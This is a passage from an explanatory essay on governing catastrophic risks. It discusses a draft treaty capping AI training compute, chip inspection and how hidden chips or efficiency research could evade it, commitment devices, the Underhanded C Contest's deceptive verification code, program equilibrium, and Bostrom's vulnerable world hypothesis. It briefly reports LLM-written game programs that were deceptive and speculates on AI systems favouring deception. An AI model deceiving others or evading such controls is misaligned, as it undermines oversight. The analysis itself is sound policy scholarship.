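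One of the authors, Alexandr Wang, now helps run one of the competing projects as Meta's chief AI officer. In a November essay that VOA quotes, he warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to depart from their default path.

### A treaty on computing power

In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building it prematurely. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and supervise those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, in a facility open to monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

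The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the draft would ban new models trained with even a tenth as much computing. The draft sets the limit this low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need.

Computing hardware is easier to inspect than most other parts of AI development. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all of those chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory and check later that they were where their owners said. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city, and is clearly visible in satellite images.

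Small groups of chips are much harder to find. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. At that rate, the time needed to reach the treaty's limit would be:

| Hidden H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | About 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 3 days |

A thousand chips use about 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Chips sold before the treaty took effect would be especially hard to account for, since nobody has a complete record of where they are. A country that learned to make its own advanced chips could also keep some out of the count. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chipmaking, but American export controls give it a stronger reason to catch up.

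Inspectors also have to know what the registered chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat short parts of it to check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

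A small random sample could be enough, as with the missile inspections under New START. If a developer used 5 per cent of its chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 60 chips would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of those chips. But the method requires chips that their owners cannot tamper with and some way to protect trade secrets during inspections, and it would not find unregistered chips.

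Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every eight months, then after five years a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations what once took about 1.8 × 10²⁶. To keep the limit equally strict, members would have to lower it about 180-fold, and even 16 chips could then exceed it in about ten days. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. Inspectors would find this ban much harder to enforce, since a few people with ordinary computers can make progress and leave little trace. They would have to rely heavily on interviews, informers and intelligence services, with the same risk of failure as in the search for secret biological weapons.

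Supporters can reply that the treaty could delay superintelligence by many years without catching every experiment, if it scattered research teams, kept them away from large numbers of chips and made their work illegal. A state that cheated would also risk sanctions or sabotage, which the draft allows members to use against a dangerous project. But the treaty would have to deter governments that expected a decisive advantage from cheating, and its members would give up large economic and medical benefits for as long as it lasted. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

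### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Coverage | Scope | Enforcement | Durability | Central decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges and evaluators | Companies that volunteer | Their own safety practices | Evaluators' reports and damage to reputation | Until a company changes its policy | None |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Controls, audits and board oversight | None in law | While the companies and the president support it | Slight |
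| EU AI Act | Developers that want European customers | Precautions for civilian models | Fines and removal from the market | Until the EU changes the law | Strong, but only within the EU |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchange of views and warnings of incidents | None | While both leaders want it | None |
| Deterrence by sabotage | States whose projects rivals can find and attack | Projects that a rival considers decisive | Cyberattacks, then military force | While projects remain vulnerable | None |
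| Draft treaty | The US, China and states that join them | Large training runs, chips and some research | Inspections, sanctions and sabotage | Until members leave or new methods defeat the limits | Some, to update technical rules |

The first four arrangements exist, but none limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. Companies have delayed particular training runs and releases, mostly after their own incidents. There is little sign that any agreement has slowed the race as a whole. The arrangements that could slow it are still proposals, and they depend on the United States and China, whose leaders have so far agreed mainly to hold talks.

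A world authority could search any building without negotiating for access, and lower the limit on training without asking each state to agree. The draft treaty's members could give inspectors some of the same powers in advance, but any member strong enough to resist could later take them back. Hidden chips and secret research would be no easier to detect from outside under a world authority.

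## Could new technology let rivals bind themselves without a ruler?

Agreements between rivals would be much safer if governments could make promises they could not break, and several writers have suggested that technology might make this possible. How much such technology would help depends on why rivals fail to agree.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

War is destructive, so two states that foresaw its result could divide the prize accordingly and avoid fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes go to war anyway.

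Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and war costs the two sides *a* and *b* as fractions of the prize, the shares for A that both prefer to war lie between

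*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

This range exists whenever war causes losses, as long as the sides can divide the prize and don't enjoy gambling with it. The lack of a higher authority therefore can't explain war by itself. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach a deal.

One reason rivals fight instead of settling is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B would accept a demand of up to 70 if the cost is 10, and up to 90 if it is 30. A expects to get 50 from war, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's cost is 30. A can demand 70 and be sure of getting it, or demand 90 and get 74 on average (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50). A therefore does better to demand 90, with a 40 per cent risk of war. Asking B wouldn't help, because B would claim the lower cost either way.

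In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, because Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing. A state can make its warning more convincing by mobilising its army, but that may increase the risk of war.

Some information also loses its value once the other side has it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about the Russian forces in the region than Russia knew about Japan's. Japan could not have corrected the Russians' mistake without weakening its own plan of attack.

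The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A now expects 75 − 10 = 65 from a surprise attack, and B expects 55 − 10 = 45. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking first. Both would still prefer peace, but neither can trust the other not to strike. The prospect of future dealings may not deter an attack, because the loser might not survive to retaliate.

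A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. B will then expect nothing from a war (10 − 10), so A will be able to demand the whole territory, whereas B can get 30 by fighting now. A war now is worth only 50 to A, so A would gladly promise to keep its later demands modest, but it has no way to bind itself. Fearon points out that fear of next year's peace terms is enough to make B fight now, even if B does not expect to be attacked.

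A concession can itself cause the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for further concessions. War followed, although both sides had wanted to avoid it.

Rivals can make a deal even over a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne, by drawing lots. Fearon mentions Mafia families that apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. A 60 per cent chance of the prize is worth 60 to A, more than the 50 it expects from war. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, and fighting is still worth 50, so it has a reason to break the deal. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are another case of the commitment problem.

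### Money held as security

A state could make its promise more believable by handing over money it would lose if it broke its word. *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (Hovi, Greaker and colleagues, 2012) proposes this for climate treaties. It notes that the penalties in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol were not legally binding and that countries faced no further punishment for ignoring them. Under the proposed scheme, each country deposits a large sum when it ratifies the treaty and adds to it every year until its obligations begin. Countries that meet their targets get everything back, and the others lose some or all of it, so nobody has to collect a fine from an unwilling government.

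Assadi suggests that deposits could secure peace treaties too. In the example, A could agree to keep 60 per cent of the territory and then demand the other 40 per cent next year. If breaking the agreement meant forfeiting a deposit worth 45 per cent of the territory, A would end up worse off. The deposit would have to go to someone other than B, who might otherwise accuse A falsely to get it.

Deposits might also help with private information. Druzin (2016) proposes that governments pay deposits into an international fund, and sees the signal this sends as the main benefit. A government that planned to cheat would be reluctant to pay, so those that paid would have more reason to trust one another.

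However, someone has to hold the money and judge whether each country has complied. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Russia had not pledged this money as security and may not have expected to lose access to it. But the case shows that a state may attack even when its rivals can freeze a great deal of its money, and that other states have reason to keep their money at home.

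Cryptography could reduce the need to trust whoever holds the deposit. In one common design, A, B and an arbiter each have a digital key, and any two keys release the money. The arbiter can settle a dispute but can't take the money alone. Assadi notes that decentralised escrow services already exist, mostly for ransomware and other criminal payments that banks won't handle, and that they might one day be robust enough for states. Even then, A could bribe or threaten the arbiter.

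*The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* argues that strong enforcement could make a broad and demanding climate agreement possible. But governments would first have to accept that enforcement, and Hovi thought there was little chance they would. No affordable deposit would deter a state from breaking its word if it expected to gain permanent dominance.

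### Proof without disclosure

Assadi notes that the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack, because the evidence could make them easier to destroy. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographic methods like this might one day let states share only the facts that matter for a bargain.

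In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston worked out such a method for checking that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Inspectors send neutrons through the warhead, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. These counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count that a genuine warhead will bring up to a fixed total, say 1,000. Where 700 neutrons would get through, the owner loads 300. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, apart from random variation, while a fake leaves some detectors with a different total.

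An owner could try to load the detectors to match a fake warhead. So the owner prepares two sets, and inspectors choose at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on a warhead they already trust. A cheating owner has an even chance of passing each round, so five rounds would expose the cheating about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

This method can't find warheads that the owner has hidden elsewhere. Similarly, a proof about a government's records shows that they have some property, but not that they are accurate. Perfect information wouldn't solve the commitment problem either. In the example where A is about to grow stronger, B attacks because it knows about the coming shift in power.

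### Lie detectors and AI negotiators

Documents can't show how determined a leader is to fight, but a reliable lie detector might. If B could prove that war would cost it only 10, A would demand 70 and they would avoid war. If B's real cost were 30, it might refuse the test, but A could guess from the refusal that the cost was high.

Assadi notes that current lie detection is not very reliable, and even a fairly good detector could mislead. Suppose one statement in ten is a lie, and the detector correctly identifies 90 per cent of lies and 90 per cent of true statements. Half of the statements it marks as lies would then be true.

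Governments could also defeat a perfect detector by sending someone who doesn't know the truth. In 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured American officials that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba. His government had not told him about them, so he could have passed any test. A lie detector also reveals only what a leader intends now. A's leader might sincerely promise to keep to the 60 per cent share, then change their mind or lose office.

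AI negotiators might also help by preventing mistakes. Assadi suggests that Germany, Austria and Russia might not have gone to war in 1914 if their leaders had understood that they were starting a total war. An AI adviser might predict consequences better than a cabinet, handle more complex bargains and stay calm. But Fearon's two obstacles can keep even perfectly rational governments from reaching a deal, and an AI system that bargained well for B would still have a reason to exaggerate B's willingness to fight.

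The two sides could instead tell their secrets to a neutral AI mediator, which would propose a split without revealing them. B would still have a reason to tell the mediator that it would lose only 10 from a war. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that sometimes no mediator can solve this kind of problem. If a buyer and a seller each know privately how much they value a good, and it is uncertain whether the buyer values it more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. A mediator would do better if it could check what the parties told it.

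### Treaty bots and the fake warhead

Rivals who can't trust one another might build a machine together and let it enforce their agreement. Assadi calls such machines "treaty bots" and takes the idea from Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). In the example, robots could guard the border that gives A 60 per cent of the territory. A keeps that share if it stays at peace, so attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 70 per cent. If A would have a 90 per cent chance without the robots, they must reduce that to below 70 per cent. If A keeps growing stronger, the robots must too.

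Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not hidden a weakness in the robots. The Underhanded C Contest shows how hard that can be. Its contestants write code in the language C that looks harmless to a reviewer but secretly misbehaves. *The 2015 Challenge* (Underhanded C Contest, 2015) describes two countries that have agreed to disarm and need software to check each other's warheads. To protect secrets, the software compares measurements of each object with those of a trusted one and answers only yes or no. Contestants had to make it accept fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling them while keeping its real weapons.

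The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, sponsored and helped design the challenge for the 2015 Underhanded C Contest. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries, all of high quality. In Linus Åkesson's winning program, one part stored each measurement as an eight-byte number, while another part read it as a four-byte number. The comparison therefore covered only half the data and misread that half, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. Åkesson explains in *Faking Fissile Material* that contestants had to be able to pass off the hidden behaviour as a bug. Craver said the winning code looked "completely innocent, simple, short and readable", according to NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

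A stricter programming language that lets mathematicians prove what a program does might have blocked this trick. But Assadi reports that Lennart Heim cautioned that two parties could still misunderstand what they had proved. Åkesson's program also had only one simple job, while a robot army would run on vastly more code.

The rivals would also be at risk while they built the robots, as they would have been while carrying out the Baruch Plan. If A was growing stronger every month, B might attack before the robots were ready.

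### Programs that read each other

If the parties are themselves computer programs, they may not need a separate enforcer. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Take the two rival states from the payoff table, with 3 each for restraint, 1 each for competing, and 5 against 0 if only one competes. Each could submit this program:

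*If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, compete.*

If both states submit it, each gets 3. A state that submits anything else faces a rival that competes, and gets at most 1. Both therefore cooperate, even though they play only once and nobody enforces anything.

The program is fragile, because one extra space in the other's code would make it compete. Caspar Oesterheld described a more flexible version in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). With a small probability, say 5 per cent, his program restrains itself without simulating its rival. Otherwise it simulates what the rival would do against it and does the same. Two such programs always restrain themselves, even if different people wrote them, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that does so without simulating the other. A program that always competes against it gets an average of 1.2 (0.05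 × 5 + 0.95 × 1), much less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

Transparent programs can also support unfair outcomes. Suppose A's program restrains itself 60 per cent of the time if B's program always restrains itself, and otherwise always competes. If B gives in, it gets 1.8 on average and A gets 3.8. If B refuses, it gets 1. So B does better to give in if A's program is already fixed, but if both states submit this program, both compete. States that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, which gives each side a reason to commit first.

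Language models can already write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had them write and revise programs that could read an opponent's code. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive. But these programs were written for a game, and they are much easier to read than the neural network of the model that wrote them.

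That difference matters for the claim, common among futurist writers, that advanced AI systems will coordinate far better than people do. Assadi cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one. AI systems might show one another their code to prove that they will keep a promise, or modify themselves so that they can't break it. If they could bind themselves in these ways almost perfectly, they could stop harmful competition without a ruler.

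Assadi is not convinced. A neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, and AI systems like today's might understand their own networks no better than people understand their brains. He allows that AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent, because others would then be more willing to deal with them. But he thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour transparency over deception. A system would also have to know that the code it had read was the code its rival would run.

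### When everyone can sign and nobody wants to pay

People find it easier to cooperate when they share goals, and people who cared only about their shared goals would have no reason to free-ride. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers people who share some goals but care more about private ones. A "moral public good" is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Everyone who values it benefits, whether or not they paid for it.

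The paper imagines a very rich future in which each person gets satisfaction

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is the person's spending in dollars on basics such as food and shelter, and *y* is their spending on goods that only they value, such as simulations of themselves. *g* is everyone's combined spending on a shared good, such as flourishing new civilisations. Total wealth is 100 trillion dollars, and there are 10 billion people.

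| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone spends 400 dollars on basics, because beyond that another dollar on basics is worth only 0.025 to them, the same as a dollar spent on simulations. A dollar given to the shared good is worth almost nothing to them. But if everyone agrees to give a dollar, the shared good receives 10 billion dollars, which is worth 0.05 to each person. That is twice as much as they would get from a dollar of simulations, so each person spends 100 dollars on basics and gives the remaining 9,900.

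Coordination raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505. But someone who keeps their money while everyone else gives reaches about 755, so each person still has a reason to free-ride.

If technology made it easy to write contracts that nobody can break, people could sign an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough others sign. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, but if it requires only 90 per cent, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them.

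Forethought modelled a contract of this kind for 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good 1 per cent as much as a dollar spent on themselves. In the equilibrium it found, each person has about an 89.5 per cent chance of signing, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1 per cent, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 per cent, the contract almost never succeeds, although each signer would pay 1 dollar for a benefit worth about 900 dollars.

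Some contracts also pay the signers a small sum if too few people join. That makes signing less risky, but it doesn't stop people from hoping that others will pay. Better prediction might not solve this, even if it let a contract's designer invite exactly the people who would accept. Anyone who expected this could modify their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The designer would then leave them out and the others would pay, but if everyone did this, nobody would pay for the good.

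The designer could commit in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might change their values before the designer committed. Forethought is unsure whether any voluntary scheme would work, and says it has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has paid. For now it prefers governments that can tax people to fund shared goods.

It also describes how people could cooperate without contracts or taxes. If the universe contains vast numbers of people who reason alike, someone who decides to fund the shared good has evidence that the others will too. That removes the temptation to free-ride, but only for people who treat such evidence as a reason to act.

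These results depend on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good the money would do. If that remained true, coordination would not lead them to give more.

### Would perfect commitment replace a singleton or create one?

Binding promises may work better between a few governments than among billions of people. Suppose that, in Forethought's example, ten governments each tax a billion people. If one government takes a dollar from each citizen for the shared good, each citizen gains 0.005 but loses simulations worth 0.025, so no government acts alone. If six act together, each citizen gains 0.03 per dollar, which is more than the 0.025 lost, so the deal is worthwhile. As in Barrett's models, cooperation may stop at six, because a seventh government can benefit without contributing.

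If all ten governments could bind themselves never to sign a smaller deal, each would know that staying out would end the project, and all ten would gain by joining. A government that acted before the others made this commitment could still free-ride by binding itself never to pay.

Robots guarding one border would not be a singleton, because the states on either side would still decide everything else. But an agreement broad enough to stop the slow competition that worries Bostrom would also have to keep new rivals from arising and members from leaving. It would then have both powers that Bostrom requires of a singleton, even without a ruler.

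Commitment technology could also make a world government easier to create by consent. If the Americans had been able to bind themselves in 1946 to give up their bombs, for example, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to reject the Baruch Plan.

The same technology could help a coalition seize power. Three equally strong states might split 100 units of resources and have about 33 each. If two of them could bind themselves to stay together and share the gains equally, they might take everything and have 50 each, minus whatever they lost in defeating the third. Without binding promises, each would worry that its ally would turn on it afterwards.

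Members of a permanent agreement would also need some way to change it. If every change required everyone's consent, a single member that benefited from an outdated rule could keep it in force. If the members instead let a majority or a machine decide for everyone, they would create a central decision-maker.

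## Is a world authority needed when a single actor can cause the disaster?

Even unbreakable promises between governments would not be enough if a small group in one country could cause a disaster everywhere. The Montreal Protocol survived Russian delays and illegal Chinese factories because the ozone layer could withstand small amounts of extra CFCs, but a ban on a virus able to kill billions of people could fail because of one laboratory.

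### How reliable everyone would have to be

Suppose 200 states ban something, and each has the same chance *r* of keeping the ban in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one breach that year is

1 − *r*²⁰⁰

The table compares this with the chance that more than 20 states break the ban, which might be how many it takes for a slowly accumulating pollutant to become dangerous.

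| Chance that each state keeps the ban for a year | Chance that more than 20 states break it | Chance that at least one state breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | Almost 0% | 87% |
| 99.9% | Almost 0% | 18% |
| 99.99% | Almost 0% | 2% |

A ban that still works when 20 states cheat is fairly safe even if states are only 95 per cent reliable. If one breach is enough to cause disaster, even 99.99 per cent reliability is too low, because the chance of a breach within a century is then about 86 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, each state's yearly chance of a breach would have to be about one in two million.

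The problem is worse with weapons that individuals can use. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of trying to misuse a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. Police would have to stop 99 per cent of attempts to reduce the chance of a successful one to about 1 per cent. If all 8 billion people on Earth had access to the weapon, there would be about 8,000 attempts a year, and police could miss only one in 800,000 to keep the chance that low.

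These figures hold only if failures are independent. If all 200 states relied on the same detector and it failed everywhere at once, the yearly chance of a breach at 99.9 per cent reliability would be 0.1 per cent instead of 18, but one failure might lead to many breaches. Copycats could make attacks more frequent than the figures indicate. States also differ in reliability, and the least reliable one matters most. If 199 states were 99.99 per cent reliable and one was only 80 per cent reliable, the yearly chance of a breach would be about 22 per cent.

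### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn one because it has been lucky.

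An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have leaked or someone would have rediscovered it. Some people would then have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

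His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

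- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent serious crimes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability.

| His example | How the disaster happens | What might prevent it |
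|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | A few individuals use a cheap and very destructive weapon | Policing in every state |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | Powerful states gain by attacking first | An authority able to restrain states |
| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Millions of people each do slight damage because it benefits them | Rules that every major polluter has to follow |
| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

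A world authority would not help much with the last type, because by definition even well-coordinated people would have judged the technology safe. In 1954, for example, American scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the energy of a nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. A world government's scientists could make the same kind of mistake.

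### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom sees only two general remedies. The first is extremely effective preventive policing, which would let states stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. The second is effective global governance, which would settle the most dangerous conflicts between states, even when some states had strong reasons not to cooperate.

He doubts that changing people's motives would do much to reduce the danger from weapons that are easy to make. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in any of five ranges, each ten times as high as the one before (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). Halving the number of willing attackers prevents a disaster only if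 the original number would have been enough to cause one and half that number would not. The chance of this is about 6 per cent, since halving a number moves it about 30 per cent of the way across one of the five ranges on a logarithmic scale.

As an example of intensive policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

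Bostrom does not recommend building such a system. He says his hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

His practical suggestions are more modest. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. He also suggests background checks for some laboratory workers, better monitoring of disease outbreaks and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

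### Does policing everywhere require a single authority?

Bostrom says that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to lack the means of preventing it, including a state that refused to watch its citizens out of respect for their privacy. But each state could police its own territory under a common duty, so policing everywhere would not require a single world police force.

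Such a duty already exists for weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, soon after the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to ban terrorists and other private groups from making, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also secure dangerous materials and control exports. The resolution bound all members at once, including those that had never joined the treaties on these weapons.

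Governments have carried out the resolution unevenly. By the time of a UN review in 2022, all but a handful of the 193 members had submitted at least one report on their efforts. But the committee overseeing it relies largely on what governments tell it, and cannot inspect or punish them. UN reviews have found steady progress in passing laws but serious gaps, especially in securing biological materials. Some poorer states lack the staff and equipment to enforce the laws they have passed. Bostrom points out that countries do not coordinate their checks on who may handle dangerous pathogens, so someone with bad intentions can look for the country with the weakest rules.

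No private group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon, but it is unclear how much the resolution contributed to this, because the materials are difficult to get anyway. The resolution could do little in places without a working government. The Islamic State group used mustard gas in 2015 in a part of Syria outside the government's control. Capable police can also fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with the nerve gas sarin in 1994, and the police had not stopped it by the time it attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later.

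A common duty to prevent attacks may be easier to sustain than a treaty on pollution, because each state has the most reason to comply when all the others do. In Barrett's climate treaties, a country often does best by staying out while others act. Suppose each state without proper policing adds a 5 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that would hit everyone. If all the other states do their part, a state that neglects its duty raises its own risk from zero to 5 per cent. But if 20 states already neglect theirs, the yearly risk is about 64 per cent and one more adds less than two percentage points, so the remaining states have much less reason to comply.

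Smallpox posed a similar problem, because a single infected country could reinfect all the others. Although the World Health Organization could not compel anyone to act, richer countries gave money and vaccine to poorer ones, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. But nearly every government wanted the disease gone, and nobody was trying to hide infected people as a terrorist would hide a weapon. A campaign against polio that began in 1988 has taken far longer, and the wild virus remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

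Other states can also put pressure on a government that neglects its duty. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sends assessors to check countries' controls on money laundering and the funding of terrorism. It publishes a list of countries that fall short, which makes banks warier of dealing with them. A similar system could put some pressure on states to comply with Resolution 1540. But North Korea and Iran have stayed in the list's strictest category for years, and in the earlier example one unreliable state was enough to push the yearly risk above 20 per cent.

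Independent inspectors would add a second layer of protection that a world police force with nobody to check it would lack. If a state's police stopped 99 per cent of attempts and inspectors caught 99 per cent of the rest, only one in 10,000 would succeed.

### Where states would need something above them

National policing does not protect anyone from attacks by states. In a situation like "safe first strike", governments with perfect control over their citizens would still have a reason to attack one another. Bostrom adds that stronger control at home might make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

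A central authority might also respond faster. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could use a newly published laboratory result to cause mass destruction. Governments might have only hours or days to respond, too little time to negotiate a treaty. He suggests governments could build surveillance systems in advance and keep them mostly switched off. States could also give an international agency emergency powers over one field, such as the power to order every DNA supplier to stop making a particular sequence. The agency could make decisions for everyone in that field without being a world government.

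The global authority in Bostrom's argument could have a narrower scope than a world state, because it would not have to make states cooperate on trade or most other matters. But it would have to prevent wars between great powers and stop them from building the most dangerous weapons, so it would presumably need to be able to defeat any of them. That would give it something close to the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if it left taxes and territory to the states. He says one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also do for this argument.

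### The dangers of watching everyone

Universal surveillance would put many innocent people under suspicion. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is planning an attack. If the surveillance software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom expects that if attackers had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning 100 innocent people for each real plotter.

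Nick Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and let majorities suppress unpopular opinions and ways of life. Even a system that was usually switched off would be ready for a tyrant to use, and permanent tyranny could be as bad as the disasters the system was meant to prevent. He suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one built in a panic.

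These safeguards would help against a single corrupt official or agency, but less so if one government gained control of all the supposedly independent bodies. Monitoring materials and laboratories threatens privacy much less than monitoring everyone, and it can work as long as the weapon requires rare equipment or skills. It would not work for a weapon made of glass, metal and a battery, because these are all common.

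### If the hypothesis is false

Another reply is that there may be no black ball. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to easy mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, a world authority would bring its dangers without the benefit of preventing such destruction.

Bostrom replies that the case for stronger governance grows with the probability that the hypothesis is true, so it doesn't require certainty. The absence of such a disaster so far cannot rule out a substantial risk, just as decades without nuclear war cannot show that the risk of one was small. But a small probability would justify giving up only a little freedom, and Bostrom offers no estimate from which to judge how much.

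### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposes making the world harder to harm in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that newer technology has often solved problems that older technology caused, as with air pollution, but only because people deliberately worked on them. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and favour those that don't concentrate power. He calls this approach "d/acc", for decentralised, defensive acceleration.

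In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) objects to Bostrom's wearable tags, arguing that central authorities are often the source of the danger. His main example is Covid, where government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that central authorities can make large mistakes. If they control everyone's response, nobody else can correct those mistakes in time.

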